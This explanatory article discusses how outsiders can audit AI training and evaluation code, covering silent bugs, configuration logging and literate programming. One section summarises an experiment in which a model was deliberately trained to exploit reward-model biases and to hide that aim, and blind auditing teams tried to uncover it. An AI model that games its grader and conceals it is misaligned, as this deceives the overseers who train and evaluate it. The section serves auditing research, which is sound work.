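# Making AI training and evaluation code reviewable by outside auditors

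## What outside auditors check in AI code, and what testing the model leaves out

Reviewability is how well a competent person who did not write a piece of code can establish what it does and whether it supports the claims made for it. It matters in artificial intelligence because the companies and research groups that train models make claims that nobody can confirm by using the product. For example, a developer may state that it kept private data out of training, or that a model reached a certain score on a safety test. The evidence for such claims is in the code that trained and tested the model, and in the data and settings used.

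Auditors are people or organizations outside the developer who check its claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should verify the leading companies' safety and security claims, and should have deep access to unpublished information to do so, including how training works. They point out that financial auditors already see confidential material on similar terms.

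### One model, from raw data to test score

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights. The training pipeline is all the code, data and settings that turn raw data into a finished model, and outsiders see little of it for most commercial models. Apertus 1.5 is an exception. A Swiss group led by the universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS released it in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and published the code and data. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) write in *Apertus 1.5* that readers can trace every claim in their report to something the group released.

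The pipeline starts with data preparation. Code collects text, images and audio, removes what the developer has ruled out, and converts the rest into tokens, the numbered fragments that a model reads. Apertus excludes restrictively licensed material and pages whose owners have opted out of crawling, even if the pages were crawled before the opt-out. For the first generation of the model, its developers also removed personal information. Each of these promises depends on a filter, and a filter that fails may be a silent bug, an error that gives wrong results without a crash or a warning. Training would run as usual on data that the developer had promised to leave out. The error could also carry over into later runs, because Xu and colleagues convert their data into tokens once and reuse the files.

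In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token. Apertus 1.0 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and version 1.5 continues from there with roughly 4 trillion more for the small model and 2 trillion more for the large one. The code is a modified copy of Megatron-LM, a library for spreading training over many processors. A configuration file sets which parts of the code run and with what values. A wrong setting can be expensive and hard to notice. For example, training for the first generation included a measure to stop the model memorising passages word for word. If a setting had switched that measure off, the model would probably have scored about as well on ordinary tests, but it would have reproduced more of its training text.

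A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so supervised fine-tuning trains it further on example conversations. The code at this stage picks the examples, removes any that overlap with test questions, and puts the rest into a chat template, a fixed format that marks who is speaking. A template error can teach the model to write the user's half of the conversation. If the overlap check fails, the model trains on test questions and its later scores mean less.

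The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it toward the attempts that earn higher reward. A grader, either code or a second model, scores each attempt. Apertus is trained with graders that can verify answers mechanically, then on pairs of answers scored by a judging model. The small model gets one more stage, which steers it toward a published charter of principles. The model may learn the grader's mistakes. For example, a grader that accepts lucky guesses makes guessing more common. Some graders also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and nobody could tell from a single reply whether a grader had done so.

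The evaluation harness is the code that gives the model test tasks and tools and collects its answers for scoring. It doesn't change the model's weights, but a mistake in it changes what people believe about the model. Xu and colleagues report that an optional "thinking" mode raises the small model's results in mathematical reasoning by up to 20 points. That figure depends on the harness switching the mode on and off correctly and recognising right answers in both cases.

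The group also released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, for each main stage. An auditor who notices odd behaviour in the final model can test the earlier copies to find where it began. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses the term "model flow" for this whole sequence of data, code and checkpoints, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release, including the configurations and data mixtures.

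The code a developer publishes is not always the code it ran. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, awards a point for code that lets third parties train and run the model. According to the index's guidance, reproduced in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), that code "does not need to match the code used internally". A developer could therefore earn the point honestly while an auditor reviews code that differs from what the developer used.

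### What an auditor gets to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts auditors' access by what it lets them do. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the model and studies the outputs, much as a customer could. With white-box access, the auditor can read the model's weights, watch its internal activity and fine-tune it. Grey-box access covers the range in between, such as seeing the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Outside-the-box access covers material beyond the model itself, such as source code, training data, documentation, settings and the results of internal tests.

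The names can confuse software engineers, for whom white-box testing means testing with access to the source code. Under this scheme, an auditor can have all of a model's weights without seeing any of the code that trained it.

Casper and colleagues compare black-box auditing to judging software without reading or changing its source. The auditor cannot try every possible input or separate the model from a filter in front of it, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw. Access to code and data lets the auditor trace a problem to the decision that caused it. It also saves labour, since the developer may have spent weeks or months finding the settings for a fine-tuning test. Brundage and colleagues add that some risks come from how a company runs its systems and protects its secrets, which testing the model alone cannot assess. When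 developers do grant deeper access, they typically do so through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public.

### Can a stranger get from the claim to the result?

A useful test of whether code is reviewable is whether a competent outsider can trace a developer's claim to the code behind it, the code to the run that used it, and the run to its result. Access alone is not enough, because a developer could hand over a million lines of code and the auditor could still learn nothing from them.

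If a developer claims a 20-point gain in mathematics, an outside auditor should be able to find out which checkpoint the developer tested, which harness version and configuration produced the two scores being compared, and what the model answered. If any of this information is missing, the auditor has to take the developer's word for the claim. Each claim has to be checked separately, because one company can have a reviewable evaluation and a reward function that nobody outside the team could follow.

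Accountants have worked with a similar rule for two decades. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit US public companies. Its standard *AS 1215* requires those firms' papers to contain enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions, and to determine who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. An amended version that takes effect on December 15, 2026 keeps this requirement.

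The PCAOB requires audit records that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit can understand. It adapted this idea from government auditing, where reviewers had long judged audits in which they had taken no part. Some people who commented on the draft thought that only a partner with many years of experience could understand all the work. The board instead required only a reasonable understanding of auditing and study of the company's industry and its accounting issues. The counterpart for AI code would be an engineer who has trained models elsewhere and studied this type of system but has never worked on this one. A member of the public would not qualify, nor would the author's former teammate, who knows too much to fairly test whether an outsider can understand the code.

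AI audits should copy a rule from the accounting standard *AS 1215*. When papers are missing, the audit firm must produce other persuasive evidence that it did the work, and oral explanation alone does not count. Under this rule, an engineer could describe the reward function on a video call to clarify a written record, but not to replace one. The analogy is imperfect because *AS 1215* covers auditors' notes on their own work, whereas in AI the record has to come from the party being audited, which may prefer to record little.

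Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that organisations using automated systems to help decide matters such as credit and welfare should keep technical and organisational records at every stage, from commissioning a system to investigating its effects. They borrow from English administrative law, in which courts mostly review whether a public body followed a proper process rather than the merits of its decision. The records should be accurate, comprehensible to the reader, proportionate in their detail and relevant to whoever will hold the organisation to account.

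Cobbe and colleagues ask for more than the accountants do, since they also want a record of why the organisation wanted the system at all. But they argue that recording everything indiscriminately can hide a process as effectively as secrecy does. They also describe an "unwitting" opacity, in which nobody conceals anything but nobody thought to write it down. Training teams seem especially prone to this, because they have little reason to note why they dropped a dataset until somebody asks.

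### Four teams and a hidden objective

A 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives some idea of how much the material around a model adds to testing the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a defect and asked four teams who knew nothing about it to find it.

The defect concerned reward models, which are graders trained to imitate human judgements. The researchers generated documents describing 52 fictional biases in these graders, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate whether or not it belongs there. They continued pretraining the model on these documents until it had learned the claims. Fine-tuning and RL then reinforced the exploitation of 47 of the biases. The model also exploited the other five, and even new ones described only in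 a prompt, so it had evidently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Further training taught it not to reveal this.

| Team | Access | Time with someone at work | Total researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 hours | 1.5 | Found the objective |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 hours | 31 | Found the objective |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 hours | 10 | Found the objective |
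| 4 | Queries to the model only | More than 14 hours | More than 70 | Did not find it |

Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into features a person can inspect. Team 1, a single researcher in New York, looked at which features became active on a sentence about "potentially concerning behaviors" and reached the planted documents by 10:49 a.m. The organisers split the team in two because most of the researcher's teammates, in California, were not yet up.

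Team 2 took a less direct route and found a real silent bug. A data preparation step that should have removed certain markers for hidden reasoning had missed them in 44 of about 70,000 fine-tuning examples. The team used the marker to draw out more strange behaviour, although Marks and colleagues think an invented marker would have worked too. Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's replies, sampled hundreds of continuations, and noticed repeated mentions of reward models and of an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those words when a recurring fictional name led it to the same documents.

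Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15 percent of the behaviours. The model can list all 52 biases when asked directly about the fictional Oxford study, but Team 4 had no way to know it should ask about that study. The team also could not rule out that somebody had simply trained each behaviour into the model.

The comparison between Teams 3 and 4 is the most informative, because in practice both teams studied the model only by querying it, but one could also search its training data. The teams still differed in their members and the hours they spent. The set-up also favored data access, because the planted documents made up one in 10,000 of the sequences in the pretraining sample and stated the secret in plain words, which a flaw that arose by accident would seldom do.

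None of the four teams received the training code, so the game is better evidence for outside-the-box access in general than for reading code. Reading the code would presumably have been even faster, because the reward in the RL stage simulated a grader with the 47 biases, and anyone who read it should have found them there. Real developers do not deliberately write their models' flaws into the reward, so an auditor should expect those flaws to be harder to find.

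### Why publishing the code does not settle it

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair. They discussed visa lotteries, tax audits and credit decisions, and disputed the belief that transparency would fix their problems.

Experts can miss flaws in the code they review. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error and remained for two years in code that anyone could read. The same line of code can also behave differently with another version of a library it relies on. Machine learning systems are even harder to review this way, because the code shows the learning method but the data determine the resulting rule. Even someone who has read the published rule cannot tell whether it was the one applied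 to them.

Kroll and colleagues describe ways to verify a process while keeping parts of it secret. One is the cryptographic commitment, a digital version of a sealed envelope. A company commits to a file's contents in advance and can later prove that it has not changed them.

Most of this also applies to language models, and the point about learned rules applies more strongly. Apertus's pretraining code would look much the same whatever the model had learned. But many of the claims that auditors check are about what the developer did, such as which data it excluded, what it rewarded, and how it scored a test. Code is close to direct evidence for those claims, provided it is the code that ran. It is weaker evidence for claims about what the model will do.

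In 2021, while lobbying on the draft of the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and Kroll and colleagues rank black-box evaluation, which tests a system only from outside, as the least powerful method available.

An outside audit requires more from a developer than publishing code. The code has to come with its data, its configuration and the versions of the software it depends on, and an auditor should be able to run it as well as read it. The developer also has to show that this code was used for the run in question. An ordinary log isn't enough by itself, because anyone with access to the file can rewrite it. Most of this is hard to add afterwards. Kroll and colleagues found that the tools available during design are far more powerful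 than those that can be added to a finished system, so much of the work falls to the people who write the training code.

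## Writing training code that a stranger can follow

The core of a training program is short. The program takes a batch of text, has the model predict each next token, and computes the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. It then computes the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to lower the loss. Finally, it updates the weights and starts on the next batch. *nanoGPT*, a small public codebase by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, does this in a training file and a model file of about 300 lines each. It can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 in about four days on one machine with eight GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. A competent engineer could probably read both files in an afternoon.

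Code for large models takes far longer to read than code for small ones, partly because of the scale and partly because of choices that programmers could make differently.

### Why large training programs are hard to read

A large model does not fit in one GPU's memory, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. With data parallelism, each GPU holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across GPUs, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. The GPUs must exchange partial results at the right moments, so a multiplication that takes one line in nanoGPT may involve several files and a few rounds of messages. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks for Large Language Models* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training BLOOM, an open model with 176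 billion weights, took 384 GPUs three and a half months. BLOOM's training code combined parts of two frameworks, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed.

A training library has default settings, a training script changes some of them, and whoever starts the run can change more on the command line. In *OLMo-core*, the training library of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2), adding `--model.float8_config.enabled=true` to the command switches the matrix multiplications to 8-bit numbers. Someone who read only the script would not know that a run had used 8-bit numbers.

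Much of the code that a training program runs also comes from shared libraries rather than the developer. One such library is PyTorch, which handles the basic arithmetic. Yu and colleagues list several bugs that appeared only because PyTorch had changed and a framework had not been updated to match.

Many mistakes in training code stop the program, but an error in the arithmetic often leaves a gradient that still points roughly the right way. The loss keeps falling, perhaps a little more slowly than it should, and the team has no correct curve to compare it with.

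### Two micro-batches and a wrong average

One such silent bug remained in widely used training libraries until October 2024, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. When a batch is too big for memory, the program can split it into micro-batches, add up their gradients and update the weights once at the end. This technique, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

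Suppose one micro-batch has 100 tokens at a mean loss of 2.0 and another has 300 tokens at a mean loss of 1.0. The total loss is 100 × 2.0 + 300 × 1.0 = 500, so the mean over all 400 tokens is 1.25. Code that averages the two micro-batch means instead gets (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5.

```
# Buggy
def batch_loss(model, micro_batches):
    n = len(micro_batches)                          # 2
    return sum(mean_loss(model, b) / n
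               for b in micro_batches)              # 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5
```

The bug distorts training as well as the reported loss, because the program computes the gradient from that loss. Each token should have a weight of 1/400, but each token in the short micro-batch has a weight of 1/200 and each token in the long one has 1/600. A token in the short micro-batch therefore counts three times as much in training as one in the long micro-batch.

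Nothing in the function looks wrong. Dividing by the number of micro-batches gives the right answer whenever they all have the same number of tokens, which is presumably how the bug got past so many people. The repaired version counts the tokens first:

```
# Fixed
def batch_loss(model, micro_batches):
    n_tokens = sum(count_targets(b) for b in micro_batches)   # 400
    return sum(sum_loss(model, b) / n_tokens
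               for b in micro_batches)              # 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25

# Run before training: splitting a batch must not change its loss.
assert close(batch_loss(model, [short, long]),
             batch_loss(model, [short + long]))
```

`count_targets` counts the tokens the model has to predict and skips padding, the filler that makes texts equal in length. The last statement is an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false. With the buggy function, the assertion compares 1.5 with 1.25 and fails, so the run never starts. A stranger can check the function against the rule in the comment above the assertion. The test has to split the batch unevenly, because the buggy code would pass if it split the same batch into two halves of 200 tokens.

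### How the mistake survived, and what the fix left behind

Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, traces the discovery to 2021 in *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024). The problem stayed in the libraries until another developer, Benjamin Marie, rediscovered it in October 2024. A popular explanation was that rounding errors built up as the program added gradients. Unsloth kept the overall batch at 16 examples, split it into different numbers of pieces, and found that more pieces gave a higher loss. When it removed the division altogether, all the loss curves coincided, so the divisor was the cause.

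Unsloth also claims to prove that the bug always raises the loss, but the proof assumes that every piece has the same total loss regardless of length, so shorter pieces always have higher means. If the two means in the example above are swapped, the correct loss is 1.75, but the buggy code still reports 1.5. Because the bug can raise or lower the loss, an auditor cannot rely on a suspiciously high loss to find it.

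Hugging Face published *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) a day after Unsloth's post. Much public training code uses Hugging Face's transformers library, whose training loop relied on a default loss function in each model's code. The library's designers had never meant the function for that purpose. Hugging Face fixed the most popular models first and asked volunteers to help update the rest.

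The same error appears when the micro-batches are on different GPUs, because each GPU has only its own token count. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024), a post by a member of the transformers team, shows how to collect the counts from all of them. This adds a round of communication, and the post leaves users to decide whether the exact result is worth the extra time. A stranger reading the code would need to know which option the developer chose.

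The post's listing for several GPUs appears to contain another silent bug. PyTorch's `no_sync` mode stops GPUs from combining their gradients. Programmers normally use it for every micro-batch except the last, when the GPUs combine their accumulated gradients. The listing uses `==` where it should use `!=`, so it turns the mode on only for the last micro-batch. As written, the GPUs would update their copies of the model with different gradients, and the copies would drift apart.

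Repairs can also make code harder to read. In the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user found that a version released after the fix multiplied the loss by the number of accumulation steps and then divided it by the same number, and asked why. Later, mmathew23, who works on Unsloth's code, reported that transformers 4.57 set a flag on some models that made the library scale down a loss that Unsloth had already scaled. Each library's scaling was reasonable on its own, so only someone who read both could see that the division happened twice.

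### What researchers know about bugs in training frameworks

Yu and colleagues collected 308 resolved bugs from three public frameworks: 168 from DeepSpeed, 131 from Colossal-AI and 9 from Megatron-LM. Two of the researchers sorted the bugs by symptom and cause. Their agreement was poor at first (0.5, where 1 is perfect) and rose above 0.9 after they discussed the categories.

The most common symptoms were crashes, wrong results from a program that otherwise ran normally, and failures to build the software. The most common causes were misuse of a library's functions, incorrect implementation, configuration errors and missing checks on inputs. Spreading the work over many processors adds four more causes: putting data on the wrong device, faulty communication, mishandling of divided arrays, and processes interfering with one another. Almost any cause could produce any of the main symptoms,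 so knowing the symptom does little to narrow down the cause.

Some bugs would worry an auditor more than a crash. In Colossal-AI, a data loader fed the model the same prompts over and over. Colossal-AI also kept reporting that machines were "running normally" after they had failed. DeepSpeed updated the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, only after the step it was meant for, so that step used a default value.

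Forty-eight percent of the fixes changed ten lines or fewer. This is partly encouraging for reviewers, since the fault is often small and local, but it also means they may have to find one wrong line in a very large codebase. One repair to Colossal-AI, by contrast, took nearly five months and touched 1,775 lines.

The sample understates silent bugs, probably by a lot. It includes only problems that someone reported and labelled as bugs and that developers fixed through a linked change. A bug that only slightly changes the loss may never be noticed or reported. Megatron-LM's low count of nine bugs also doesn't mean it is the most reliable of the three.

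The tool in *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) looks for silent bugs by running a small model twice, once with simple code on a single GPU and once with the distributed code under test. Both runs start from identical weights and data. The tool records the inputs and outputs of each part of the model, the gradients and the updated weights, and compares them between the two runs.

The two runs never match exactly, because computers round, and adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. So the tool first measures how much difference rounding alone can make by rerunning the simple version with its input changed by about one rounding error. Differences well beyond that indicate a bug. In the two cases the researchers plotted, the bug's effect was around a hundred times the size of a rounding error. To find the faulty part, the tool feeds each part the same fresh input in both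 versions, so a mistake early in the model can't affect the results of later parts.

The team reproduced 11 known silent bugs from old versions of Megatron-LM and its companion library TransformerEngine, and the tool caught all of them. Two scaled the loss incorrectly, much like the averaging bug. One failed to update weights, and another divided the layers wrongly, so the program trained a different model than its users had specified. The tool also found three bugs in the newest releases. NVIDIA confirmed all three and had fixed two by the time of the paper.

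For one bug, the researchers compared the tool with the usual method of watching the loss. The faulty run's loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct run's by 3 percent. The tool needed one step and 54 seconds. This is one bug on small hardware, but it shows why a normal-looking loss curve is weak evidence that training code is correct.

The tool supports only those two NVIDIA libraries, checks one configuration at a time, and requires the simple version to fit on one GPU. It also relies on the simple version being correct. If that code averaged the losses wrongly too, the runs would agree and the tool would miss the error. A check on the original Megatron-LM would not cover the changes in a modified copy such as Apertus's.

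A developer can keep a slow, plain version of each important calculation next to the fast one, with a test that compares their results. A stranger can then read the plain version to learn what the fast one is supposed to compute.

### One long file or many modules

The evidence for the choices below comes from particular cases. None of these studies timed strangers working with two versions of a pipeline.

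When a model's training code is in one long file, a reader meets each step in the order it runs, and nobody can break that training by changing code for another model. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the successor to nanoGPT, partly follows this approach. It covers the whole path from raw text to a chat window and, according to its description, has no "giant configuration objects, model factories, or if-then-else monsters". Willison (2025) put it at around 8,000 lines in *nanochat*, a blog note on the release. The code is in separate files, but a single script runs the full sequence.

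When models share a module, developers only have to fix a bug in it once. Hugging Face had to apply its loss correction to each model separately because each one had its own copy of the logic. Shared code can also have proper tests. OLMo-core, for example, comes with a test suite and a type checker, which catches some mismatched inputs before the program runs. But a change made for one user reaches everyone, as users of transformers 4.57 found.

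OLMo-core's layout is a sensible compromise. It has one official script for each model size, and the scripts use tested modules. A stranger can start with a script and open a module only when a claim depends on it.

Marin, an open project that started at Stanford, has researchers write an experiment as a list of steps that depend on one another. Its complete example for a tiny model is a very short script that chooses a dataset, converts it to tokens, sets the batch size and learning rate, and trains the model. Anyone can see what the run consists of. But the script calls a function named `default_train`, and the reader has to open it to learn what the defaults are. Keeping these details in a separate function is fine as long as the reader can find them.

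### One printed configuration

Layered settings are easier to follow if the program works out every value at the start, prints the full list, and then reads settings only from that list. Engineers call this list a fully resolved configuration. The reader doesn't have to work out which layer's value applies, and the team can store the list with the run record.

nanochat shows why even simple code needs this. The user sets one number, the model's depth, and the program calculates the width, learning rate, training length and the rest from it. That makes a very readable command, but the values appear nowhere in it. The program also picks its number format according to the GPU it finds, unless the user has set an environment variable. The same command can therefore do different arithmetic on two machines.

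A printout of a run's settings can expose blunders. Colossal-AI once had a communication buffer with a default size of 12 terabytes, which its developers later changed to 12 megabytes, and anyone who saw the value in a list might have questioned it. The full list for a large run is long enough to discourage reading, so it helps to print a short list above it of the values that differ from the defaults. The printout also shows only what the program was supposed to use. In the DeepSpeed learning-rate bug, it would have shown the intended rate while the program used another, and catching that kind of mismatch takes assertions.

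### Assertions and names

An assertion can turn something the author knows into something a stranger can read and a machine can check. In training code, useful assertions check that every token has equal weight in the loss, that all copies of the model are identical after an update, and that no excluded document is in the batch. Yu and colleagues found that missing input checks were among the most common causes of the bugs they studied, so they advise framework developers to add more of these checks at the points where users call the code.

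Assertions have drawbacks. Comparing copies across thousands of GPUs takes time, so a team may run the check only at the start or every thousand steps. Because of rounding, each check needs a tolerance, and a tolerance that is too loose lets bugs through. Assertions also catch only the errors somebody thought to check for. Python, the language of most training code, skips them when run with the `-O` option, so an auditor should confirm that they were active in the real run.

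Good names help for a similar reason. If a paper describes the loss as an average over predicted tokens, a variable name in the code should reflect that. Hugging Face's repaired loop calls the divisor `num_items_in_batch`, which doesn't specify what an item is. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, *Gradient accumulation*, the count for ordinary text prediction excludes the first position of every sequence, because nothing predicts it, while the count for some other tasks includes every label. Fireworks AI, which offers training as a service, makes the divisor an explicit setting with the default `num_loss_tokens`. A reader can check that name against a paper without opening the function.

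Renaming a variable takes less effort than having each new reader work out what it means. The drawbacks are that other people's programs depend on the old names, and that research code changes faster than the papers about it, so a name that was right last year can mislead, as an outdated comment can.

### Where safety-relevant steps go, and what to delete

The filters that drop excluded data, the measure against memorising text, the removal of test questions and the reward all bear directly on a developer's promises. If the code for each is in one place, an auditor can read it closely and skim the rest of the pipeline. If every data source has its own filter, the auditor has to check every filter, and the developer has to remember them all.

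A check kept in a single place can be bypassed. In a DeepSpeed bug unrelated to safety, the developers wrote a wrapper to put new arrays on the GPU and applied it to four of the functions that create arrays, but missed two others, whose arrays went to the CPU. A data filter can fail the same way if somebody adds a new source that does not pass through it, or if the program reads a stored copy of the data that predates the filter. An auditor therefore has to check whether any data can reach the model without passing through the filter. The developer can make this easy by having the training step reject any data that lacks the filter's mark.

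Dead branches are code that no current run uses, such as an abandoned optimizer or a setting nobody turns on. They slow down a stranger more than the team, because the team knows to ignore them. Deleting them shortens the review and removes the risk that someone switches one on by accident. But an auditor may be examining a model that the developer trained a year ago, and an old branch may be the only way to repeat that run. Version control mostly solves this problem because it stores every past state of the code, as long as the developer records which state each run used. For example, nanochat's public speed ranking lists the date and code version for each entry made with the project.

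### What the open pipelines show at small and large scale

nanochat is small enough that a stranger can both read and run it. Training a model of GPT-2's ability costs about $48, and the same code runs more slowly on one GPU with nearly identical results, so an outsider can cheaply test whether the parallel version computes the same thing as the simple one. Karpathy also asks contributors to declare any substantial part that a language model wrote and that they do not fully understand, a rule that is as much about readability as credit. But the project's file list contains only one test file, for the code that generates text, so a reviewer has to rely mostly on reading the code.

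Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 30, 2026, presents five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, all trained with the same three-stage recipe, along with the code, data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on one eight-GPU machine, and the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. Because the recipe is the same, someone who has understood the small run has understood most of the large one, apart from the code that distributes the work. However, repeating a run is not automatic, because according to the notes for Ai2's training library, its ready-made software environments may fail on a cluster with other hardware or drivers.

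Ai2 credits this openness with letting independent researchers find unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of human-written text. But these findings concern models and data, and none is a bug that a stranger found by reading the training code.

Marin's larger model, with 32 billion weights, is the best test of readability at scale because the project publishes its mistakes. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how one researcher kept the run going through a summer and about 6.4 trillion tokens. The run moved from one type of chip to another. Around step 70,000 the loss began to spike, and after several failed remedies the researcher switched to a slightly different model architecture and continued from the existing weights. No single script therefore describes how Marin 32B was trained. A reader needs the sequence of configurations and the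 reason for each change, and Marin's system logs the settings, code versions and datasets for every step.

Near the end of a training run, the Marin team lowered the learning rate and moved to better data, as is usual, and two silent faults surfaced. A stored mathematics dataset was contaminated, and the method for shuffling the training data was too weak. It computed each new position with a simple arithmetic formula, which left enough of a pattern to shift the loss. The team cleaned the data, adopted a stronger shuffle and reran the final phase. Marin develops its code in public, so any outsider could have read the shuffling function, but the team discovered the flaw only after the loss jumped.

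## Explaining the code in prose and keeping the explanation true

Code shows what a program does, but an auditor also needs to know what its developers meant it to do and why. Readers of Marin's shuffling function, for example, could see its formula, but not whether the team had judged it random enough or had never considered the question. Someone has to explain this in plain language and keep the explanation true as the code changes.

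### One file for people and machines

In *Literate Programming* (1984), the computer scientist Donald Knuth suggested that programmers write a program mainly as an explanation for people. They keep one file that mixes prose with pieces of code, in whatever order is easiest to follow. A tool called tangle extracts the code and rearranges it into the order the computer needs. Another, called weave, turns the same file into a typeset document with a table of contents and an index.

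Knuth's system, WEB, worked with Pascal. Linux Journal's *Literate Programming Using Noweb* covers noweb, a simpler tool by Norman Ramsey that works with any programming language. The example below uses noweb's notation for a filter for training data. The developer in the example has made the same promise about opt-outs as the developer of Apertus.

```
We promised to leave out every page whose owner has opted out of
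crawling, including pages we collected before the opt-out. The
filter therefore ignores the collection date.
```

<<drop pages whose owners have opted out>>=
site = site_of(doc.url)
if site in opted_out:
    dropped["opted out"] += 1
    continue
@
We cannot look up the owner of a page that has no address, so we drop
those pages too. We lose some harmless text this way.

<<drop pages with no address>>=
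if not doc.url:
    dropped["no address"] += 1
    continue
@
The full filter checks for an address first, because site_of fails
without one.

<<filter.py>>=
def allowed(docs, opted_out, dropped):
    for doc in docs:
        <<drop pages with no address>>
        <<drop pages whose owners have opted out>>
        yield doc
```

Each name in double angle brackets stands for a piece of code. Tangle replaces the names in the last piece with the code they stand for, which gives a ten-line program:

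```
def allowed(docs, opted_out, dropped):
    for doc in docs:
        if not doc.url:
            dropped["no address"] += 1
            continue
        site = site_of(doc.url)
        if site in opted_out:
            dropped["opted out"] += 1
            continue
        yield doc
```

Here `opted_out` holds the sites that have opted out, with a date for each, and `dropped` counts the pages that the filter removes.

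These ten lines are easy to read on their own, but they don't include the date of collection, and a stranger could not tell from the code whether the author left it out on purpose or forgot it. The prose makes clear which it was. It also starts with the promise, which is what an auditor cares about, although the program has to check for an address first.

Knuth thought this freedom of order was perhaps WEB's greatest asset. He also found that WEB improved the programs themselves. Programmers tend to skimp on error handling because a long block of it in a short routine hides the routine's purpose. In WEB the block gets its own section, so programmers have room to write it properly. Knuth reported that writing and debugging took no longer in total, because having to explain the code prevented mistakes. This is one enthusiast's experience with a tool he designed, and Knuth warned readers to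 discount it accordingly.

### Why few programmers took it up

WEB was hard to learn. Ramsey's paper *Literate Programming Simplified* blames its complexity for an "artificial barrier" to trying the idea at all.

A simpler tool still leaves the extra build step. John D. Cook, in the blog post *Literate programming*, points out that a programmer can start writing longer comments at any time, but adopting a literate tool means giving up ordinary code files. The rest of the team has to switch too, because otherwise colleagues will edit the extracted program. Suppose an engineer finds that the filter removes more text than expected, and changes one line of `filter.py`:

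```
        if site in opted_out and doc.collected > opted_out[site]:
```

The filter now drops only pages that the developer collected after the opt-out. Older pages get through, which breaks the promise. The literate file still has the old rule. If someone runs tangle again, it will overwrite the edit without a warning. Otherwise, auditors will read an explanation that doesn't match the code in use.

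Knuth handled local edits with a separate change file, which lists the lines to replace and leaves the main file unchanged. He also had new users run tangle on its own source and check that the output matched the program they had received. An auditor can do the same check by extracting the code again and comparing it with the file that the developer ran.

Cook's other objection is that most code is routine and gains little from an essay. One reader of the post, who used a version of WEB for about two years in the 1990s, found it terrific for complex mathematics, which made up less than 10 percent of the code, but a nuisance for boilerplate. Another reader doubts that there is a single best order for presenting code, since people look up the part they need that day. Auditors often read this way too, so an index from claims to code may be more useful to them than a narrative explanation.

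The best argument for literate programming comes from a developer of the algebra system Axiom, who got some old code back after ten years and knew how it worked but not why it was there. An auditor who examines a training run a year later is in a similar position. Literate programming is probably worth the trouble only for a few parts of a pipeline, such as the data filters and the reward.

### What notebooks kept and lost

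Literate programming did spread in one form, the computational notebook. Sun and Staron (2025), in *Literate Programming with LLMs?*, credit notebooks with reviving interest in it during the 2010s, especially in data science. A notebook, such as Jupyter, is a page of cells, some holding prose and others code. The author runs a code cell with a click, without a tangle step, and the reader sees the results directly below the code that produced them.

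Notebooks lack the freedom Knuth gave authors to present code in any order, because a reader who runs the cells from top to bottom needs them in the order the computer does. But the author can run the cells in any order and more than once, and the notebook keeps the effects of every run. For example, a notebook may load 1,000 documents and have a cell that drops the shortest tenth. Running that cell once leaves 900 documents, and running it again leaves 810. The notebook then shows one cell and the number 810, but someone else who runs everything once gets 900.

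Jupyter prints a number beside each code cell to show the order in which the cells were run. A gap in the numbers can mean that a cell was rerun or deleted, so the saved output may not match the code. The dependable way to check is to restart the kernel and run every cell from the top. Auditors should do this with any notebook that a developer offers as evidence.

### Lighter ways to explain code

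Most teams explain their code in less demanding ways. The table shows how each might look for the opt-out filter.

| Method | In the opt-out filter | What an auditor learns beyond the code |
|---|---|---|
| Self-documenting code | The function is called `drop_opted_out_pages` | What the author believed the function does |
| Comment that gives a reason | "Ignore the date: the promise covers older pages" | That the author left out the date on purpose |
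| Design document | A plan in which every data source passes through this filter | What the team set out to build |
| Decision log | A dated entry: the team considered counting opt-outs only from their date, and refused | Which options the team rejected, when and why |
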